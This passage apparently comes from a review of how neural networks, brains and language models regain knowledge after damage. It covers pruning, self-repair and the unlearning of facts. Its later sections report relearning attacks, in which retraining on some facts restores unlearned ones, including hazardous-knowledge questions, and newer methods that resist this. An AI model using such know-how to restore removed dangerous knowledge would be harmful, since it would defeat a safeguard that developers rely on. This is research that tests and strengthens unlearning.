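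They ran the experiment 380 times with each of two kinds of damage. When the damage was random noise, performance on the original task had improved in 65 per cent of runs after the first sweep, and it was still better in more than half of them after 50 sweeps. When the damage came from learning another set of pairs, performance had improved in 63 per cent of runs after the first sweep, but it was better in fewer than half after five sweeps. These figures don't measure how much each run improved. Even so, they show that a brief improvement after unrelated training is weak evidence that an ability has survived in any useful form.

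Stone and Jupp's proofs also assume a linear network, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to some kinds of nonlinear network. The formula is far off for Hinton and Sejnowski's network, which recovered held-out words after practice on 18 of its 20 words but not after practice on 15. According to the formula, practice on 15 words should have produced five-sixths of the gain from practice on 18.

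### Recovery without generalization

Practising some items can also improve others through generalization, when the items follow a rule that the learner can infer from the practised ones. Stone and Jupp contrast this with an extreme case in which the items have nothing in common. If riding a unicycle and speaking French used the same connections in the brain, someone who had forgotten both might improve their French by relearning to unicycle. Learning to unicycle would not teach French to someone who had never known it.

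In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre argued that earlier explanations had not properly separated generalization from the effect of a surviving trace. They measured how closely the weights of a retrained network resembled its weights right after the original learning. In networks with intermediate units, unpractised items recovered even without generalization. When Atkins and Murre varied the conditions of the original learning, the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back towards their old values. This is more direct evidence of a surviving trace than better performance alone, since generalization gives no particular reason to expect the weights to move back.

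In networks without intermediate units, they did not find recovery on its own in this way. That seems to conflict with Stone and Jupp's proofs, which apply to exactly such networks. The number of items may explain the difference, because the proofs require that there be no more items than weights. If there are enough practised items to determine all the weights, and the held-out items call for nearly the same weights, practice will improve performance on the held-out items even in a network that never learned them. Stone and Jupp derive this result and say that a similar conclusion is implicit in Atkins and Murre's work.

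### Removing a clause from a logic network

The older experiments damaged networks with noise, lesions or new learning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge returns in a similar way after deliberate unlearning. It used two-layer networks whose knowledge is visible in the weights. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and has to output whether they satisfy a logical formula. A typical formula has four clauses of four variables each and is satisfied when all four variables in at least one clause are true.

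Some units in the first layer have strongly positive weights from the variables of particular clauses and push the answer towards yes. Others push it towards no, which prevents mistakes when a few variables from different clauses happen to be true. The researchers treated each clause as a separate piece of knowledge and removed one or two of them, the target clauses, with three methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to raise its error on the target clause.
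- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to get better at the target clause, records how the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the original network's outputs on data that do not involve the target clause.

They chose settings that stopped the network from recognising the target clause in a standard test case but preserved the others as well as possible. Then they retrained it for up to 60 rounds on examples of the target clause, all the clauses, or only the other clauses. They counted the target clause as recovered once the network recognised 80 per cent of the cases that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of rounds to recovery, among runs that recovered, for formulas in which no two clauses share a variable.

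| Method | Target clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the target clause often returned when the network was retrained on only the other clauses. Both methods had barely changed the network's weights. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of weights and 1 means an unrelated one, the difference between the old and new patterns was below 0.02. When clauses shared variables, recovery from the other clauses was faster and more reliable. It took 25 rounds after gradient ascent, with 17 per cent of runs failing, and 6 rounds after the task-vector method, with none failing. This fits the older explanation that the effects of practice spread through shared weights.

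The recovery times are based only on how often the network correctly answers yes. Retraining might simply have made it more likely to answer yes to anything, which would also bring back the target clause. This explanation is less likely because the same data almost never restored the target clause in the distilled networks.

### Why the distilled network behaved differently

The student started from random weights, so it had no earlier solution to return to. On the same scale, its weights differed from the original network's by about 1, the value for unrelated patterns. It had learned the other clauses through a different solution, and further training on them only reinforced that solution.

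The student's failure to learn the target clause from data on all the clauses is harder to explain, since those data included the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding has little room for another clause. The student may also have needed more training. With four clauses, perhaps a quarter of the examples involved the target. If that made learning four times slower, the student would have needed about 68 rounds instead of 17, but the experiment stopped at 60.

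The student can serve as an approximate never-trained control, since it had learned every clause except the target. Kodama and colleagues do not report a separate one. If the student took 17 rounds of direct practice to learn the target clause and the network after gradient ascent took 7, the savings score is 1 − 7/17, or about 0.59. For the task-vector method it is about 0.41. These scores are modest for networks whose weights had hardly changed, mainly because one clause is easy to learn anyway. The student is an imperfect control because it learned by imitating a network that knew the target clause, and its weights before retraining came from a different training procedure.

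The clearer evidence of a surviving trace is therefore the target's recovery after training on the other clauses, with the target itself held out. The student almost never showed this recovery. Both it and the original network had learned the other clauses, but only the original had ever learned the target.

### Back along the path of erasure

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways that practice on other clauses might restore the target. The erasure might be so slight that almost any small change in the weights could undo it. Or, because the clauses share features, the retraining might push the weights specifically towards their earlier values.

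To test whether retraining restores the original encoding or shifts the weights at random, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each unit's weights for each clause: the change that would return the erased network to the original, and the change that retraining actually made. They calculated how much of the second change lay along the line of the first. For the target clause's weights, after retraining on other clauses, this averaged at least 98 per cent for both gradient ascent and the task-vector method. A change in a random direction would give about 42 per cent for a clause of four variables and 29 per cent for one of eight. They conclude that random drift is a poor explanation and that retraining tends to restore the original encoding.

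The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. It ignores direction along the line, so a unit that moved further from its original weights would score as high as one that moved back. The return of the target clause suggests that the important movement was back toward the original weights, but the score alone does not. The formula also treats all the variables in a clause alike, so almost any training might move their weights up or down together. Two such changes would lie along nearly the same line whether or not one was undoing the other. Atkins and Murre's measure of how similar the weights are to their learned values does not have the first problem.

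Experiments on small networks can show that this kind of recovery is possible and which weights changed, but not how common it is in large models. A fact or skill in a language model depends on many layers and lacks the clear boundary of a clause, which has a fixed list of variables and is either satisfied or not. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

The theory does not settle what to expect from large models either. They store many items in shared weights, which should help retraining on some items bring back others. But spare weights would weaken this effect, and Hinton and Plaut note that networks with enough training tend to use different units for unrelated items, which would weaken it further.

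## Pruned networks that regain their accuracy after brief retraining

Retraining can undo an erasure that only changed a network's weights, because it can change them back. Pruning deletes weights, so any accuracy a pruned network regains has to come from the weights that remain.

### Deleting weights and repairing the damage

Engineers prune networks mainly to make them smaller and cheaper to run. An early method, from 1989, had the title *Optimal Brain Damage*. The usual procedure has three steps:

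1. Score every weight or unit by how much the network seems to need it.
2. Delete the ones with the lowest scores.
3. Retrain what remains, usually on the same kind of data as before.

The simplest score is the size of the weight, on the assumption that a weight near zero has little effect. Wanda, a common method for language models, multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of the signal it receives. A weight of 0.1 that receives signals of about 10 gets a score of 1, while a weight of 0.5 that receives signals of about 1 gets a score of 0.5, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first.

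*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) measures the immediate damage from pruning two of Meta's Llama language models. It uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Deleting half the weights of Llama-3-8B with Wanda raised its perplexity from 5.83 to 8.96. Deleting exactly two weights in every group of four, a pattern that computer chips can exploit, raised it to 21.58. The increases were smaller for the larger Llama-2-13B, from 4.57 to 5.54 without the pattern and 8.39 with it.

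The researchers repaired such damage by adjusting the surviving weights until parts of the pruned network reproduced the original network's outputs on 1,024 samples of text. Repairing small parts separately worked slightly better than repairing large ones. In one model with half its weights removed, perplexity was about 15.5 after they repaired half a block at a time (a transformer is a stack of similar blocks) and about 16.4 after they repaired 24 blocks together. Much of the damage was evidently local, and the surviving weights could make up for it without relearning the whole task. But the repair used the original network's outputs as its target, so it can also put back information that the deletion destroyed.

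Larger cuts usually need ordinary retraining on text. *TraceNAS* (2026) removed 60 per cent of Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion weights and retrained the model on up to 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had trained the full model on about 2 trillion. The full model averaged 70.2 per cent on eight multiple-choice tests. The pruned model averaged 60.7 per cent after 10 billion tokens of retraining, 62.8 after 20 billion and 63.1 after 50 billion.

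Guessing would give about 34 per cent on these tests, so the pruned model's final margin over guessing was roughly 80 per cent of the original's. Recovery was uneven. The pruned model scored 91.3 per cent on science questions, against 93.8 for the full model, but 62.4 against 77.7 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last 30 billion tokens of retraining added only 0.3 points to the average, so a little more of the same would probably not have closed the gap.

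### What the surviving weights contribute

A pruned network might recover because its surviving weights still hold most of what it learned, or because a network that small can learn the task quickly anyway. The never-trained control is a network with the same shape as the pruned one but new random weights.

Zhuang Liu and colleagues ran this control on image classifiers in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019). For several methods that delete whole filters, the units that detect patterns in an image, they trained networks of the pruned shape from random weights. Training lasted either for as many passes through the data as the large network had received or for longer, to match its total computation. These networks generally did as well as the pruned and fine-tuned ones, and sometimes better. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning is often useful because it finds a good shape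 for a small network, and that the inherited weights matter less.

The experiment compared final accuracy, so it doesn't show that nothing useful survives pruning. The random networks received full training, while the pruned ones received a much shorter round of fine-tuning. As with Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's reading networks, networks with equal final scores can differ greatly in how much training they needed.

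However, the paper also reports that when the researchers deleted individual weights instead of whole filters, random networks could not match the fine-tuned ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights and reset each surviving weight to the random value it had before training. In small image classifiers, the sparse network often learned as fast as the full one and became just as accurate. When they gave the same connections new random values, the network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They called the successful combinations of connections and starting values "winning tickets".

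Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets and found that the original starting values helped only when training used a small learning rate. With the larger rate that gave the best accuracy, new random values worked just as well. Frankle and Carbin had needed a lower rate, or one that rose gradually at the start, to find winning tickets in deeper networks. With Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, they later addressed this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, rather than to their original values. Rewinding produced successful sparse networks even in large image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

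So Liu's result applies best to networks that have lost whole filters and then get a full course of training, and the lottery-ticket result to networks that have lost individual weights. The two results are compatible because the choice of surviving connections can preserve information from training. A winning ticket reset to its starting values contains no trained weights, but training determined which connections to keep. Evci and colleagues found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2022) that such networks tend to relearn the solution that the pruned network had already reached. A network with the same connections as a pruned one is therefore not always a clean untrained control, even with every weight replaced.

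Later researchers also questioned the fine-tuning used in the comparison. It normally uses the small learning rate from the end of the original training, which limits how much a damaged network can change. Renda, Frankle and Carbin showed in 2020 that repeating the larger learning rates from earlier in training worked better than standard fine-tuning, even when retraining started from the surviving weights' final trained values. Le and Hua found in 2021 that, with a suitable schedule, randomly pruned networks could outperform carefully pruned ones that had received standard fine-tuning. If the method of retraining can matter more than the choice of weights to delete, good recovery is weak evidence that the scores in step 1 identified the weights that held the knowledge.

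*Small LLMs* (2026) compares language models at fixed amounts of retraining. The researchers trained a network with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half and retrained it. As a control, they trained a network of the reduced size from random weights. They also pruned Meta's released model. Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests.

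| Half-size network | Tokens after pruning, or from scratch | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10 billion | 3.10 | 48.7% |
| Pruned | 10 billion | 2.62 | 62.9% |
| Pruned from Meta's model | 10 billion | 2.58 | 65.0% |
| Random weights | 30 billion | 2.80 | 55.0% |
| Pruned | 30 billion | 2.55 | 64.7% |

After 10 billion tokens, the pruned network had a lower loss than the control had after 30 billion, so its savings score was more than 1 − 10/30, or 0.67. The exact score can't be calculated from these figures because the control never reached that loss. On a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, the pruned network scored 67.8 per cent after 10 billion tokens and the control scored 38.4 per cent.

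Something substantial must have survived in the pruned network. But tripling the training cut the difference in loss from 0.48 to 0.25, which fits the older finding that random networks catch up with enough training. The savings score also leaves out the 200 billion tokens of original training. That is appropriate for measuring what survived, but an engineer deciding how to build a small model from scratch would have to count them.

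Extra training before pruning seems to have added little. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as the researchers used for their network, but after pruning and 10 billion tokens of retraining, its loss was only 0.04 lower than their network's. One possible reason is that a half-size network cannot keep most of what the model learned from the extra training. Another is that Meta trained its model on different text, while the researchers used the same collection before and after pruning.

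### Deleting the neurons behind a concept

Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller try to keep the parts most important to its performance. Pruning can also target the units that hold a particular piece of knowledge. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons tied to place names and tracked where in the network the concept reappeared during retraining.

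The researchers used three small language models: DistilBERT, with 66 million weights, DistilGPT2, with 82 million, and GPT-2. (The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion weights, but its results cover 12 layers, which matches a much smaller version.) They fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the data) to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded, on average, to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Finally, they retrained each model in the same way, but for up to eight epochs.

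The scores below are F1 scores for all types of names, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of the real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
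| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In one DistilBERT run, the score for place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and returned to 0.941 after two epochs of retraining. Deleting the neurons most tied to people's names gave similar results.

To find out where the concept had returned, the researchers ranked the neurons again and compared the layers, adjusting for how many neurons each still had. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons in the upper half of the ranking fell from 22 per cent before the damage to 9 per cent after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26 to 8 per cent and layer 5's rose from 15 to 21. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. GPT-2 fits this conclusion less well, because its highly ranked neurons ended up spread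 fairly evenly across the layers and the last layer's share rose from under 1 to 11 per cent.

After the researchers deleted the neurons in the top half of the ranking, other neurons had to fill it, whatever the network knew. Shifts between layers are therefore weak evidence on their own. The words that individual neurons respond to are stronger evidence. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze" and "Administrative". After two epochs of retraining, its strongest words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had taken on a new role and kept part of the old one.

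Lo and colleagues also propose that some neurons were primed to take over because they already responded to related words. They compared the meanings of the five words each neuron responded to most strongly before pruning and after retraining, scoring their similarity from −1 to 1. In DistilBERT, neurons that became strongly tied to place names tended to have high similarity scores, but the scores varied widely, and the researchers warn against drawing a definite link. The layer averages for people's names fit the idea poorly. After eight epochs, the last layer had the strongest ties to people's names, yet its average similarity was only 0.04, so most of its neurons now responded to quite different words.

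The experiment's design cannot show whether DistilBERT's seemingly dramatic recovery came from restoring a trace of its earlier learning or from learning the task again. Each epoch of retraining included about 15,000 sentences with more than 7,000 place names labelled with the correct answers, and the researchers held none of these names back. Recovery in two epochs is not obviously fast either, since the original fine-tuning took only three. A suitable control would be a DistilBERT with the same neurons deleted before it had learned to label names. Like the damaged network, it would still contain a good deal of information about places from its general training on text.

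Another difficulty is that removing random neurons from DistilGPT2 did far more harm than removing the ones most tied to place names. A neuron can respond strongly to place names without being necessary for labelling them. Lo and colleagues say that recovery was slower after random deletion. Those networks did score lower after two epochs, but they had started lower and gained more in that time, 0.111 compared with 0.069 after the targeted deletion. Both kinds of damaged network also finished above the undamaged one, which suggests that the original three epochs had not been enough to train DistilGPT2 fully.

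Later tests come closer to separating the two explanations, though they change weights instead of deleting neurons. The clauses that returned without practice in Kodama and colleagues' logic networks are much better evidence of a surviving trace. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model to change. Changes to the parts where the model seems to look up facts were harder to reverse by retraining than changes to parts chosen by other methods. This suggests a concept may come back easily because the researchers removed the wrong parts.

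### Takeover without any training

Some recovery needs no retraining. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They used factual prompts to test a language model with 7 billion weights, and disabled one of its attention layers, which combine information from different words in the text. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, partly compensating for the disabled one. Other late layers, which normally suppress the most likely answer, suppressed it less.

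All of this happened while the model processed a single prompt, with its weights unchanged. It also happened in a model trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might lead a network to develop redundant parts.

Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that self-repair occurs in models of several families and sizes, but is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt. They traced part of it to a step that rescales a model's internal signal to a standard size. Suppose a signal has a part worth 6 that favours the right answer and an unrelated part worth 8, at right angles to it. Its overall size is 10, so after rescaling the right answer gets 0.6. If researchers disable a component that supplied 3 of the 6, the overall size falls to about 8.5, and the right answer gets about 0.35 instead of the 0.3 it would get if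 the size had stayed at 10. This difference comes from the rescaling alone, without any other part of the network taking over what the disabled component did.

A network that still answers correctly right after an ablation already had another way to reach the answer, or enough signal left over, while one that answers correctly only after retraining may have had neither. To distinguish these cases, experimenters have to test the damaged network before retraining it and count only later gains as relearning. Because other parts of a network can take over immediately (the Hydra effect), a small drop in performance after an ablation does not show that the disabled part was unimportant.

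Brains can recover in both ways. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) modelled a person repeating words with a preferred system and a less used alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely and left the alternative intact, the alternative took over. Partial damage to both systems did more lasting harm. How well the model recovered therefore depended on whether one system remained intact, as well as on the amount of damage.

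### Sudden and gradual damage

The speed of the damage can also matter. Engineers can delete all the chosen weights at once or prune in rounds, retraining after each. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues reported that pruning in rounds let them shrink the image classifier AlexNet about ninefold without losing accuracy, compared with about fivefold in one step. Retraining after each round allows the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, and the next set of scores then reflects their new roles.

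However, pruning in rounds often involves more training overall, which could explain some of its advantage. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches systematically and found that pruning in one step worked better for removing a small share of the network, while pruning in rounds worked better for removing a large share.

In *The effect of temporal pattern of injury on disability in learning networks*, Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2012) trained a small three-layer network to produce random patterns, then deleted 80 units from its middle layer while training continued. When they deleted all 80 at once, the number of wrong outputs jumped and then fell steadily. When they deleted one unit every ten steps, the first 20 deletions did little harm. Errors then rose sharply, but to a lower peak than after the sudden damage. Once the deletions stopped, the network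 recovered at about the same pace as it had after the sudden damage.

In this version, gradual damage made the network less disabled at its worst point but no better at relearning. In a second version, the researchers assumed that learning almost stops when more than 25 outputs are wrong. A network that lost 30 units at once passed that limit and never recovered, while one that lost them slowly stayed below it and recovered. The permanent difference follows from the assumption, which Saeedghalati and Abbassian base on the idea that severe damage also harms the mechanisms of learning. The experiment cannot test whether the assumption is true of brains.

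The contrast they wanted to explain is between patients with strokes and patients with slow-growing brain tumours. In 2007 Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau argued that research on recovery had relied too heavily on strokes, which destroy tissue suddenly and often leave lasting deficits. Low-grade gliomas are tumours that usually grow over years. Surgeons can sometimes remove large amounts of brain tissue along with them, even from regions that strokes suggest are indispensable, without obvious loss of function. According to *Rewiring neurotransmission after parietal damage in the human brain*, a project summary Desmurget wrote for the French research funder ANR, 95 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours had surgery without detectable functional loss.

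Strokes make the brain look like a set of specialised parts, while slow tumours make it look as if one part can do the work of another. Karl Lashley, who argued for the second view after removing tissue from rats' brains in the early twentieth century, called this property equipotentiality. *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain* (Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, 2010) presents a network model built to explain both outcomes.

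*Presurgical Executive Functioning in Low-Grade Glioma Patients Cannot Be Topographically Mapped* describes a model with two functions and two subnetworks. Each subnetwork contributes mainly to one function and slightly to the other. Sudden damage to one subnetwork badly impaired its main function and left the other function almost intact. When the same subnetwork deteriorated slowly while training continued, its main function declined only a little, even by the time the subnetwork was completely gone, because the other subnetwork had adjusted its connections and taken over. The small decline occurred because the remaining subnetwork was overloaded with both functions.

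According to Keidel and colleagues, relearning is limited after sudden damage because the surviving tissue is already tuned to other tasks and has little capacity to take on a new one. When damage is gradual, the failing subnetwork still does part of the job at each stage, so the other subnetwork needs only a small adjustment. The weak links between each subnetwork and its secondary function are essential, since training could not strengthen a connection that did not exist. Makin and Krakauer likewise claim that surviving regions strengthen capacities they already had, although in the model the strengthening goes far enough to replace the lost part.

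In Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's simulations, however, slow damage harmed the reading of rare irregular words more than a single lesion did. A network that relearns while it is being damaged may use its shrinking capacity for whatever it is trained on most.

Strokes and gliomas differ in more than speed. A glioma can grow among neurons that still work, whereas the tissue at the core of a stroke is dead. Surgeons often keep patients awake, stimulate the exposed brain with a weak current and avoid places where this disrupts speech or movement. The 95 per cent therefore partly reflects surgeons choosing carefully what to remove. Animal experiments are a better test of speed, because researchers can remove the same tissue in one operation or in several. According to Desmurget's summary, recovery is consistently better after removal in stages.

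Surgeons sometimes operate on the same tumour twice, so they can test directly for takeover. *Neuroplasticity* reports that some areas where stimulation disrupted a function in the first operation were no longer critical in the second. Patients with larger tumours showed less change between operations. The review suggests that their brains had already reorganised before the first operation, but they might also have had less healthy tissue left to reorganise. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* cites a case in which the area that controls movement seemed to shift backwards, across the groove that normally separates it from the area for touch. As with the macaques after a stroke, this shift alone does not show that the tissue gained a new function.

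Patients with slow tumours are also more impaired than the surgical figure suggests. *Presurgical Executive Functioning* tested 156 of them before surgery on tasks such as repeating digits backwards and switching attention. Depending on the test and the hospital, between 6 and 20 per cent had impaired scores, compared with about 7 per cent expected in healthy people. The researchers could not use the tumour's location or the connections it affected to predict who would be impaired. They suggest that the model of Keidel and colleagues would produce this result, because the parts of the network that take over would share the extra work and all become slightly worse. But so few patients were impaired on any one test that the study could have missed a real effect of location.

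## Language models that regain unlearned facts

Unlearning usually changes the values of a language model's weights without removing any, so more of the lost knowledge can survive than after pruning, which removes weights permanently. Developers use unlearning when a finished model contains private records, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, and training a new model without that material would cost too much. They then check that the model fails on a forget set, which tests the material to be removed, and still does well on a retain set, a sample of what it should keep. A model can pass both checks even if the knowledge is still in its weights.

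### How the methods work

Ordinary training lowers a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next word of a text. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting that text. Nothing in the procedure limits how far this goes, and the damage spreads to other abilities. A common variant, gradient difference, therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set:

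total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A larger α protects the retained material more. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the damage by pushing less strongly as the unwanted text becomes less likely. With its main setting, β, at 1, the push starts as strong as in gradient ascent and falls to 18 per cent of that strength once the model gives a passage a tenth of its original probability. A cruder method trains the model on wrong answers, such as that the World Health Organization dates from 1949 instead of 1948.

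All of these methods act on the model's output. Any change that makes the right answer unlikely is enough, even a small one in the last layers, so the layers that encode the fact may barely change.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a model's activations. When the model processes text from the forget set, training pulls its activations at certain layers towards a fixed random direction. On other text, training holds the activations close to their old values. Later layers then receive noise where they used to receive information about the unlearned fact. But later layers that keep their old weights could still produce the answer if the old activations returned. A related method, MLP Breaking, trains the parts of each transformer block that researchers think store many facts, so that their output points in a direction unrelated to the original one.

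Developers can also train a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtract the resulting weight changes from the original model. Kodama and colleagues used this task-vector method on their logic networks. The method does not alter weights that the extra training left unchanged. A model that already predicts a passage well makes only small errors on it, and small errors cause small weight changes, so the method may miss many of the weights that store the passage.

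### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. After unlearning, the mutual information between the weights and the removed fact should be zero, so that nobody could learn anything about the fact by examining the weights. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the same model had been trained on text from that world. If unlearning removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two worlds.

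Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so researchers devised a test that approximates it. They collect facts that a model cannot infer from one another. For example, knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 does not help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets the king's date right after retraining only on other facts, the date did not come from the retraining data.

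The test works because an unlearning method usually suppresses many facts through the same changes to the weights. Retraining on some of the facts reverses those changes and so restores the rest, much as practice on 18 of Hinton and Sejnowski's invented words brought back the other two. The test also avoids a weakness of timing how fast a model relearns. Deeb and Roger point out that a number of training steps is hard to interpret without a baseline, and that some methods are designed to slow retraining.

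They used four forget sets:

| Forget set | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on hazardous knowledge, left after strict removal of overlaps | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and random birth years | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

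The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent.

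Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget sets substantially, while training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level for all three sets that the model had learned in its original training. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, after both have had the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method.

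That figure slightly overstates recovery, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 68 per cent and the unlearned one returns to 60, the recovery rate is 88 per cent, but the model has regained only 35 of the 43 points above guessing, or 81 per cent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the separate scores from a later repetition of the test, which applied RMU to the similar Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on Years was 68.4 per cent before unlearning, 33.0 after it and 64.3 after retraining on the other facts.

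More aggressive unlearning did not prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set, which tests knowledge the model should keep, fell to 25 per cent. Retraining still restored much of the held-out knowledge of dates, so the unlearning had not removed it.

### The exception for invented birthdays

The result was different for Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35 per cent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, so accuracy on the held-out birthdays must also have been below 35 per cent, little better than guessing.

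The birthday set is also the only one of the four with a never-trained control. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, so training on some birthdays teaches a model almost nothing about the others. After RMU, however, the recovery rate for birthdays was high. Neither inference nor practice with the question format can explain that recovery, so it is stronger evidence of stored information than the more numerous results on real facts.

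Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overestimate how well the same method works on knowledge from the original training. They leave the question open because they had only one such dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, retraining did recover the birthdays, but a reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different dates. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after those two methods disappeared.

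The researchers also checked that the test can detect facts that are certainly still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 per cent. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the first half, where the birthdays had to be, intact. To stop the model from hiding birthdays in general, they made it keep answering questions about other invented people. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the forgotten birthdays and 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining on part of the forgotten set quickly raised accuracy on the held-out part to 83 per cent.

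A failure to recover is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a separate place, retraining the model on some facts would not uncover the others. The test also cannot be used for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide it into parts where learning one doesn't improve performance on the others.

### Newer methods that pass the test

Some methods from two years later do much better. Xiao and colleagues first examined which changes retraining reverses. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and across many words these lists vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, called the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change in those directions, but much less of the change in the others.

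Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share of a change that retraining reverses as

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* × variance × training steps)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose that retraining reverses 90 per cent of the change in a direction with a variance of 100. In a direction with a variance of 1, the same amount of training reverses only 2.3 per cent. This is much like the ravine in Hinton and Sejnowski's account, where the weights return quickly down the steep sides and move slowly along the floor.

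Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which forces the changes into other directions. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that filters the weight updates in a similar way. The table gives accuracy on Years, with retraining scores measured on held-out facts. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test used here to check other abilities.

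| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The last combination came close to passing, and the model lost 1.3 points of general knowledge. With RMU and both additions, the model recovered even less from its starting point but lost 7.9 points. Most of the improvement on Years came from CIR, since adding MCU alone still left accuracy after retraining at 54.9 per cent for RMU and 49.5 for MLP Breaking. On two sets of hazardous-knowledge questions, the original model scored 57.6 and 64.0 per cent. With the last combination, it scored 31.6 and 26.4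 per cent after retraining, and its general knowledge was reduced by less than a point.

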